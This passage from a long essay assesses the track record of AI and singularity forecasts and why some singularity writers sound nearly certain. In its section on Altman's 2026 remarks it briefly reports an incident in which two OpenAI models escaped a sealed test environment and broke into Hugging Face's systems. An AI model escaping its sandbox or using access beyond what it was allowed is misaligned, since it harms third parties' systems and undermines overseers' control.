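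The law therefore fails for human-level AI. It might still hold for uploading or a singularity, since someone who fears death has more reason to hope for those than for human-level AI. But nobody kept Maes's figures, and Kelly's small search for singularity predictions showed only that many people expected to live to see one.

### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and Kurzweil

Even a careful reader would have struggled to tell which early AI forecasters to trust. In 1955 a group of leading scientists proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, the event that gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of the field's main problems in one summer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, consider this forecast wildly inaccurate, but say it would have seemed the most reliable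 one available. Dreyfus, a sceptic from outside the field, was much more accurate about the AI of the 1960s, but his scepticism would have been a poor guide to the AI of the 2020s.

Kurzweil has left a longer record than most. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many specific predictions about 2009. Armstrong and colleagues later had volunteers grade them, and found the results "surprisingly good" for such detailed claims about a date ten years away. In a more generous review in 2010, Kurzweil judged 127 of 147 predictions for 2009, or 86%, entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong and colleagues call his self-assessment very inaccurate and think it casts doubt on his later forecasts.

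Vague wording leaves room for disagreement about whether a forecast came true. Kurzweil, for example, predicted that people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. By 2009 good dictation software was on sale, but nearly everyone still typed. A lenient marker might give the prediction partial credit, while a strict one would give it none. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. In 2020, another group of volunteers organised by Armstrong judged more than half of them false.

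It is too early to judge Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI (2029) and the singularity (2045). Armstrong and Sotala doubted such forecasts because they extend a trend in computing power and assume that intelligence will follow. They distinguished "grind" from "insight". A manager can often estimate when a video game will be finished because the kind of work is known, but nobody can predict when someone will have a new idea. The assumption that intelligence would follow computing power was a serious weakness in Kurzweil's argument in 2012. It looks less serious now because much of the progress since then has come from training larger models with more computing power. In 2016, most researchers expected human-level AI much later than 2029, but some forecasters' central estimates are now earlier than that.

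### Good's miss and Vinge's open range

I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. This miss is little evidence about his judgement. If "more probable than not" meant 60%, his Brier score was 0.36, somewhat worse than the 0.25 he would have got for a forecast of 50%.

Vinge said he would be surprised by a singularity before 2005 or after 2030. None happened before 2005, and the rest of the forecast has four years left. He gave no probabilities, but suppose he was 90% sure of the range, spread evenly over its 26 years, with 5% on either side. By the end of 2026, 22 of those years have passed without a singularity. The remaining four held about 14% of his original probability, and everything after 2030, including never, held 5%. Someone who started with those numbers and has learned nothing else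 since would now be about 73% sure of a singularity by 2030.

The years that passed without a singularity should therefore have lowered that person's confidence from 90% to 73%. Recent progress in AI is a reason to raise it again, but that evidence comes from the 2020s, and Vinge deserves no extra credit for it until a singularity happens. If 2030 ends without one, his score on the range will be 0.81.

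### When the error changed direction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to predict nuclear, biological, climate and AI developments. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened on four tests of AI, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

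| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts have a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95 if these probabilities are treated as simple forecasts of whether AI would reach Olympiad gold by 2025. Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received.

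Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts working within their own subjects. They overestimated progress in some technologies. Their median forecast for the cost of making hydrogen with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts expected $3.50, but the real cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

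It is fairer to count the four AI results as one large surprise, or perhaps two, than as four independent failures. The same kind of model, trained in much the same way, did well on all of them, so a forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 was bound to be wrong about all four.

But forecasters continued to underestimate AI. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred. The table combines his figures with one from the Forecasting Research Institute on a programming test.

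| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
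| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was more optimistic than most, but AI still beat it by more than three years. LEAP's panellists predicted what time horizon AI would reach by December, and AI reached roughly that level at about the time they answered.

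Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old and new rates. He also misread test scores. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4%, the natural next step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. Forecasters who add a few points a year will therefore miss the steep middle of the curve, where FrontierMath scores rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months.

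In a survey about AI progress during 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, the median forecasts were close for most tests, but not for Cybench, a test of hacking skill. On one test of fixing software bugs, respondents expected 88% and the best model reached 81%. Most respondents already expected human-level AI fairly soon, which may be why they didn't share the superforecasters' bias, but they still underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half.

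Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly". *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that the best AI forecasting systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that they too have underestimated AI. Alexander adds that some experts see nothing to explain, because a good forecaster will sometimes have several bad years in one subject, particularly if one hidden cause affects all the questions.

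### The mathematics problems

The gap was widest in mathematics. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, and it was the first of several forecasts to miss. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help solve one. They gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. Alexander reports that top forecasters in the summer of 2026 put the chance of it happening that year at only 5%.

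In September OpenAI published an AI's solution to one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids move. By October, Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, another Millennium problem, is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight that nobody could schedule. They thought its age hinted that a solution was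 probably not close.

A median of 2054 means that researchers still gave a 50% chance to an earlier date. If the chance had been the same every year, 50% over thirty years would imply about 4.5% in the first two. That is close to the 5% and 7% that other forecasters gave, so the groups were wrong by about the same amount. Bad luck could explain one miss at these odds, but it is a poor explanation when the same people also gave low probabilities to the Olympiad gold and to high FrontierMath scores.

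How a question defines success still matters. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) required that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. A proof that a mathematician found with an AI's help would not meet these requirements, although it could satisfy LEAP's question.

### The people who expected more

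Company leaders made the opposite error, but a smaller one. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks some of the most prominent predictions. By September 2026, five had been settled, and four of those had failed. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one success was the prediction of the Olympiad gold medal that superforecasters had thought so unlikely. Five predictions are too few to score anyone reliably, and these were chosen for their prominence.

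One of the four failures also illustrates Todd's rule. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That did not happen, but Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's own code in September 2026, eighteen months after the prediction. Anthropic is not a typical employer of programmers, so the forecast was further off as a claim about all code.

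*AI 2027* made more detailed predictions than any company leader, so it is easier to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at 65% of the predicted pace, a figure that combines very different results. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The scenario also predicted that the best AI would score 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by the middle of 2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%.

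The total also depends on how you average. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories, such as revenue and computing power, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and they didn't want it to dominate the result. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. They published every item, so readers can average them differently. By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%. In November they calculated that, if METR's estimates for Anthropic were right, AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

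The early predictions in *AI 2027* have been much more accurate than the superforecasters'. But they mostly describe faster versions of things that already existed in April 2025. *AI 2027* differs from other forecasts in predicting a leap from automated research to superintelligence within a year, and nobody can check that yet.

### From benchmarks to a singularity

Being right about FrontierMath does not show that a forecaster is right about a singularity. For its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled short-term questions with their estimates of long-term dangers, including those from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about 2100 as the less accurate ones.

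We can estimate how much the record should change a reader's mind. Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that human-level AI existed. Experts put it at 9% and superforecasters at 1%, so a reader who trusted the groups equally would say 5%. On the four AI tests, experts gave the actual results about 2.5 times as much probability as superforecasters did. If we count those results as one surprise, the reader should now trust the experts 2.5 times as much as the superforecasters, which raises the estimate to just under 7%. More importantly, both groups' forecasts were too low on all four tests, so the right answer may be above 9%, though we can't work out how far above from past scores.

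A singularity also requires much more than high test scores. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. The people who underestimated what AI could do were still fairly accurate about its short-run effect on the economy.

In the tournament, no group of individual forecasters beat a simple program that assumed each trend would continue, and even the groups' combined forecasts showed no clear advantage over it. But an intelligence explosion would depart from the trend, so this method, the best in the tournament, would miss one until it had started. In the same way, extending the old growth rate of world population would have missed the slowdown that proved von Foerster's formula wrong.

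The record of past forecasts supports using wider ranges. If ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time contain it only half the time, and the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges need to be about 1.9 times as wide. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts show how wide an informed range can be. Kokotajlo was 80% sure that an automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland, who works with the same model and much of the same evidence, had a range from June 2027 to October 2070.

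AI forecasters have been wrong in both directions, so the extra width belongs at both ends of a forecast range. Someone who expects human-level AI in about 20 years might be 80% sure that it will take between 10 and 40. Making that range 1.9 times as wide, on a scale where every doubling of the wait counts equally, stretches it to between about 5 and 75 years. The chance that human-level AI arrives within 5 years rises from 0.5% to 9%, and the chance that it takes more than 60 years rises from 2% to 14%.

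## Why many singularity writers are close to certain

Several of the best-known writers on the singularity sound at least 99% sure that it will happen, though forecasters' mixed record gives them little reason to be that sure. Others are wrongly thought to be certain, because readers remember their boldest sentences and forget the qualifications next to them.

### Who is certain, and of what

Kurzweil is the clearest case. According to TIME, he believes the singularity is our "inevitable destination". *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his claim that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. He attaches no probability or condition to this claim.

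Sam Altman and Elon Musk have gone further and said that the singularity has already begun. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" in July 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

Good and Yudkowsky were sure of particular steps in the argument. Good used "unquestionably" only for what would follow once somebody built an ultraintelligent machine. In Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky said he didn't see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. He has since campaigned for an international ban, so he presumably now thinks a law could work. He has also dropped a prediction, noted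 by Chalmers, that a singularity would come by 2021. He made it in a 1996 essay that he later marked as obsolete.

Vinge was less certain than the abstract of his 1993 paper suggests. There he wrote that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." But several pages later he wrote that "maybe it won't happen at all".

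Vinge was more cautious in his later talks. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely scenario that was not a catastrophe. Vinge (2010) again called it the most likely non-catastrophic scenario. Someone could agree with that and still think a singularity will probably not happen, for example by giving a catastrophe a 40% chance, a singularity 35%, and a future with neither 25%.

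*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) even describes how Vinge might be wrong. In his "Age of Failed Dreams", programmers never learn to make good use of more powerful hardware. Large software projects fail more and more spectacularly, demand for better chips falls, and Moore's law ends although physics would have allowed it to continue. In 2040, elderly enthusiasts are still asking where the singularity is. So far the opposite has happened, and AI companies are buying chips as fast as factories can make them.

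Chalmers and Bostrom hedged too. Chalmers wrote that he would not try to give "knockdown arguments". In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that many of the points in the book were probably wrong. Fewer writers are therefore close to certain than the subject's reputation suggests, though they include its most famous popularizer and the heads of some companies building AI.

### Good reasons for confidence

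Good's argument takes only a few sentences. A short argument has fewer steps that can fail, but it can also leave out premises. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine *could* design better machines, and concluded that there *would* be an explosion. That conclusion also requires that somebody sets the machine to work on its successors, that the improvements don't shrink too fast, and that each doesn't take much longer than the last. Chalmers stated most of these premises explicitly, and was less sure of the conclusion than Good.

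Kurzweil relies on a trend that has lasted for generations, and he can point to some successful early predictions. In 1990 he said that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and one did in 1997. He told Science Friday that in 1999 he first gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI. Many forecasters now give dates close to that.

A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of what an unbroken trend is worth. If something has happened on all of n occasions, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it will also happen on the next m is

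(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

On Kurzweil's chart, computing got exponentially cheaper in all ten decades of the twentieth century. His 2005 projection needed the trend to last another four decades, and the rule gives that a probability of 11/15, or about 73%. This figure is only a starting point, because we know other things about computer chips, some encouraging and some not. It also covers only the price of computing, and a singularity requires much more than cheap computers.

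The progress of AI is better evidence, but it isn't strong enough for certainty either. Yudkowsky told Horgan that Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs on evidence, is "a kind of Second Law of Thermodynamics for cognition". The second law rules out an engine that runs only on heat drawn from the surrounding air, and Bayes's theorem similarly rules out well-founded 99% confidence without enough evidence. Someone who starts at 50% needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if a singularity is coming as if one isn't.

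Nothing that happened by the end of 2026 was evidence as strong as that. If AI were going to level off in the 2030s, somewhat above human ability, the years up to 2026 would probably still have looked much as they did, with rapid gains in mathematics and programming. If those gains were three times as likely in a world heading for a singularity as in one where AI levels off, they should raise a person's estimate of the chance of a singularity from 50% to 75%.

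### Overconfidence and vivid stories

People are often wrong about things they feel certain about. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Michael Nielsen cites a 1960 experiment in which people estimated their chances of spelling words correctly. When they said they were 100% certain, they were right only 80% of the time. Nielsen thinks this matters for the singularity because even leading experts don't understand intelligence well.

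One of Nielsen's readers asked whether the people in such experiments had anything to lose by exaggerating their confidence. Nielsen recalled one experiment in which they had bet on their answers, though he couldn't say whether it was for real money. The question is sensible, but people should have found it easy to know their limits in spelling, since most had spent years at school having teachers correct their mistakes. Nobody has had that kind of practice with singularities. Kurzweil graded his own predictions, and *Machines of Loving Grace* suggests that the 86% he gave them may explain some of his "quiet confidence".

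A detailed story also tends to seem more probable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher figure, which can't be right, because a break that follows an invasion is still a break. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

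Writing about the singularity is full of stories like this. Altman imagines robots that dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots. Those robots then build chip factories and data centres. He also imagines us solving high-energy physics one year and beginning to colonise space the next. He qualified these scenarios with "if" and "maybe", but readers tend to remember them without the qualifications.

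### Doubt about the model itself

A confident forecast usually comes from a model, or a set of assumptions about how the world works. Kurzweil's model, roughly, is that computing will keep getting cheaper and that intelligence will follow. The conclusion may be 99% certain if the assumptions hold, but the assumptions might be wrong, and it is easy to forget this when reasoning from them.

Let m be the probability that the model is right, and q the probability of a singularity if the model is wrong. The overall probability is then

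0.99 × m + q × (1 − m).

If m is 70% and q is 50%, this comes to 0.693 + 0.15, or about 84%.

| Chance that the model is right (m) | Overall probability if q is 10% | Overall probability if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | 84% |
| 80% | 81% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 94% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% |

Refining the argument within the model barely raises the overall probability of a singularity. If a forecaster thinks the model is 70% likely to be right, raising the probability it gives from 99% to 99.99% adds less than one percentage point to the overall probability. With the original 99% figure, the forecaster could be 99% sure overall only by thinking a singularity 99% likely even if the model were wrong.

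A second model adds less to the overall probability than it would if the two models were independent. An enthusiast could point out that Vinge's biological route might still work if Good's argument fails. If the models were independent and each 70% likely to be right, there would be only a 9% chance of both being wrong, and the overall probability would be about 91% with q at 10%. But both could fail for the same reason. If useful ideas became much harder to find, for example, both machines and enhanced people would struggle to find them.

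### Who writes about it, and who gains

Published opinion would lean towards certainty even if nobody made any of these mistakes, because people who find an idea convincing are more likely to write about it. Suppose 1,000 people hear the argument for a singularity. A hundred of them think it 90% likely, 300 think it 50% likely and 600 think it 10% likely, so their average estimate is 30%. If half of the first group, a tenth of the second and a hundredth of the third write about the subject, there will be 86 writers. Their average estimate will be 70%, even though nobody has changed their mind, and more than half of them will think a singularity 90% likely.

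This kind of selection probably happened in the early decades. Chalmers observed in 2010 that most discussion of the singularity had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and media, and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute. He suspected that academics stayed away because the idea seemed so speculative. Those who stayed away included many of the people best placed to find faults in it. The number of books by enthusiasts is therefore a poor guide to whether they were right, though the selection isn't evidence that they were wrong.

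Some people have a financial reason to sound certain. Altman describes OpenAI as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. Such a company needs investors who believe that superintelligence is close and a public that isn't too frightened of it, and his essay serves both needs. In *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, Zeff (2025) calls the essay a classic example of Altman's futurism, which promises human-level AI soon while playing down its arrival. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz complains that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine when by default it would not be.

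Altman's incentive makes his word weak evidence, though it doesn't show that he is insincere or wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the head of an AI company would call the singularity close if it were, and a 60% chance if it were not. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that it was close should then move only to 60% after hearing the claim.

Money doesn't explain the whole pattern either. Good and Vinge had no AI company to promote. Altman does, but *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he called for limits on how fast and how far self-improvement may go, in an interview released on 6 December 2026. Such limits would restrain his own company, OpenAI, although they would also restrain its rivals.

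### Apocalypse and faith

Some scholars think belief in the singularity owes its appeal to religion. The best known is Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology. He argues in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world, which pervade Western culture, led people to expect that computers will soon become transcendently intelligent and that we will upload our minds into them. He traces the idea through *Rolling Stone*, US government reports and an engineering magazine.

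Geraci and Robinson explain that the popular science of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrows its structure from texts such as the Book of Revelation, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and the faithful live in new bodies that don't decay. In a close parallel, people in Kurzweil's books escape the limits of biology by merging with machines. Kurzweil clearly hopes to be one of them, and TIME reports that he takes 80 pills a day to improve his chances of living long enough to escape death.

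The religious explanation works less well for others. Good feared that the machine might not be docile, and Vinge thought the outcome could be human extinction rather than anything like heaven. Vinge was also aware of the comparison, and one of his 2005 slides defined the singularity as "The apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism", with a smiley face.

If Geraci's explanation covered expectations about AI in general, researchers from cultures without this tradition should expect human-level AI later. Geraci says that other approaches to AI are common in Japan. Yet in the 2016 survey of AI researchers, those from Asia expected human-level AI to arrive more than forty years sooner than those from North America did. The survey question was about what machines could do, not about salvation, so the result doesn't refute Geraci, but it suggests that people can expect very capable machines without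 being influenced by the Book of Revelation.

The origin of a belief doesn't decide whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for regularities in the planets' orbits partly because he thought God had arranged them in musical harmony, and the laws he found are still in use. Origins matter more when we have to take someone's word. If Kurzweil would have believed in a singularity whatever the evidence, his belief isn't evidence for one, and we have to examine his arguments instead.

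A related charge is that the belief is fideistic, meaning held on faith. Critics compare the singularity to the miracles of Christian doctrine because it is an enormously important event that is far off in time and that nobody has seen. They argue that believers have no good grounds for expecting it, because they have neither a proof from premises that are certain nor observations strong enough to make up for the lack of proof, but they don't claim that it won't happen.

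These critics argue that the premises are uncertain because human minds might be able to compute things that no ordinary computer can, in which case human-level AI might be impossible. This is a fair objection to anyone who says "inevitable". But nearly all forecasts fall somewhere between proof and faith. Nobody can prove that a new bridge will stand for fifty years, yet engineers don't believe it on faith. Vinge was more like an engineer than a believer, because he described several possible futures and the signs that would distinguish them. The charge of faith fits best where a writer gives no probability and names no observation that would change the forecast.

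### Altman's moving singularity

Being certain of an event is easier if its definition can change. Within eighteen months, Altman has described the singularity as past, present and future. The table lists his statements in order, from the 2025 essay to a talk in New Delhi, covered in Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026), and then two podcasts.

| Date | Altman's words | What they imply |
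|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | "We are past the event horizon" | We have passed the point of no return |
| February 2026 | Human-level AI feels "pretty close at this point" | Human-level AI is still to come |
| July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | The singularity has arrived |
| December 2026 | "on the eve of the singularity" | The singularity is still to come |

Altman made the July remark in Morse's interview *Sam Altman* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July and subtitled "How to Start a Startup". He added that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

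Journalists disagreed about what he had announced. ABC News described the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, while Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as AI that surpasses humans. Nautilus notes that Kurzweil instead thinks of it as a fusion between people and technology.

The remark sounded more dramatic because, days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident was not a singularity, because the models were still pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

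Altman wrote in the essay that "the singularity happens bit by bit", along a smooth curve that looks vertical ahead of us and flat behind us. People already use AI to do AI research faster, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He thought living through the rest would probably feel impressive but manageable.

Vinge described a similarly gradual version in 2005, when he distinguished a "soft takeoff", which takes years and whose exact beginning and end people might dispute, from a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours. The physics also partly supports Altman, because an astronaut who fell through the event horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual at the moment of crossing. But this means the astronaut couldn't tell from the view outside that they had crossed, and by the same reasoning ordinary life in 2025 could not show that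 we had passed a point of no return. Altman would need other evidence, which the essay doesn't offer.

His gradual singularity is also very hard to disprove. Astonishment at AI would be a sign of it, but so would people getting used to AI and carrying on as before, because "wonders become routine". A person can reasonably be 99% sure that AI is making technology advance faster, but only 30% sure that people will lose the ability to foresee or steer it. Someone who calls both of these "the singularity" can easily become as confident of the second as of the first.

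By December Altman was using the word in a sense closer to Vinge's. Sanders reports that Altman wanted governments to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He also said that his confidence that nothing would go wrong for people after "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) was "not super-high". On that view the singularity hasn't happened and people could still prevent it, at least for a time.

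### People who are certain it will not happen

Confident sceptics deserve the same scrutiny. Shermer (2012), in *In the Year 9595*, predicted that the singularity was "10 years away … and always will be". This is a good joke about past forecasts that failed, but those early failures can't support a claim about every future decade.

Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) went further, claiming that there was no evidence at all for a singularity and that believing even "mildly human-like AI" was approaching "requires considerable delusion". ChatGPT came out four and a half years later. The article had mistaken a lack of proof for evidence of impossibility.

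Riemer and Peter (2026) gave a more careful denial in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, a reply to Altman's July remark. They point out that a language model is fixed once its developers have trained it. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making a better one takes another training run, which people have to start. They also argue that it makes no sense to ask whether AI has surpassed human intelligence, because the two are different kinds of thing and cannot be ranked on a single scale.

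They make a good case that the world was not in a singularity in July 2026, but a weaker one that none is coming. Good's machine doesn't have to rewrite itself while it runs, because it can design a successor, and AI systems already do part of that work. The lack of a single scale of intelligence doesn't help their case much either. If machines did all AI research faster than people can, progress could accelerate whether or not anyone agreed to call them more intelligent.

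Doubt about the model also moves sceptics' estimates towards the middle. If a sceptic's model gives a singularity a 1% chance and is 70% likely to be right, and the chance is 50% if the model is wrong, the overall probability is about 16%. Selection and incentives affect sceptics too. People who merely find the idea unlikely rarely write articles about it, and an academic may lose standing by taking science fiction seriously. Nielsen thought most of the scorn had a superficial cause: the end of the human era is hard to imagine and easy to laugh at.

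Very low probabilities are sometimes justified, however. One reader objected that Nielsen's approach would oblige us to take any strange claim seriously if we lacked information about it. His example was teacups in the sky, an allusion to Bertrand Russell's orbiting teapot, which nobody can disprove. Nielsen replied that we can all but rule out a teapot orbiting Saturn, because we know how it would have had to get there. Only a few spacecraft have gone to Saturn, engineers controlled their weight tightly, and a teapot on board would have affected their steering.

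That is a useful standard for a confident denial. Nobody knows enough about the limits of machine intelligence to rule out a singularity in the same way. Known physics does rule out infinite growth, but few advocates expect it.

### Evidence or company?

In 2026, many people moved towards expecting a singularity. They may have seen strong evidence, or they may have been influenced by reading one another. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that as the singularity approached, the idea would loom larger "till the notion becomes a commonplace". But a fashion could also make the idea commonplace, so its spread is weak evidence that a singularity is approaching.

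Patel and the AI Futures Project were both responding to evidence. Patel cited results in mathematics, which other people could check. The AI Futures Project compared METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic with its own model's predictions, and admitted that it had thought such a large speed-up very unlikely. Altman and Musk are harder to assess, because neither gave a probability before or after. Musk was replying to a post about recent advances that included the Hugging Face break-in, so he and Altman may have been reacting to the same week's events.

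Even when forecasters all respond to evidence, it matters whether they respond to the same evidence. Suppose five forecasters each find something that is three times as likely if a singularity is coming. If their findings are independent, together they are 243 times as likely, and a reader who began at 50% should move to 99.6%. If all five read the same report, the reader has learned only what is in that report and should move to 75%. Many people who revised their forecasts in November 2026 had read METR's. Much of the evidence behind it was secret, so they were relying on the judgement of one small team.
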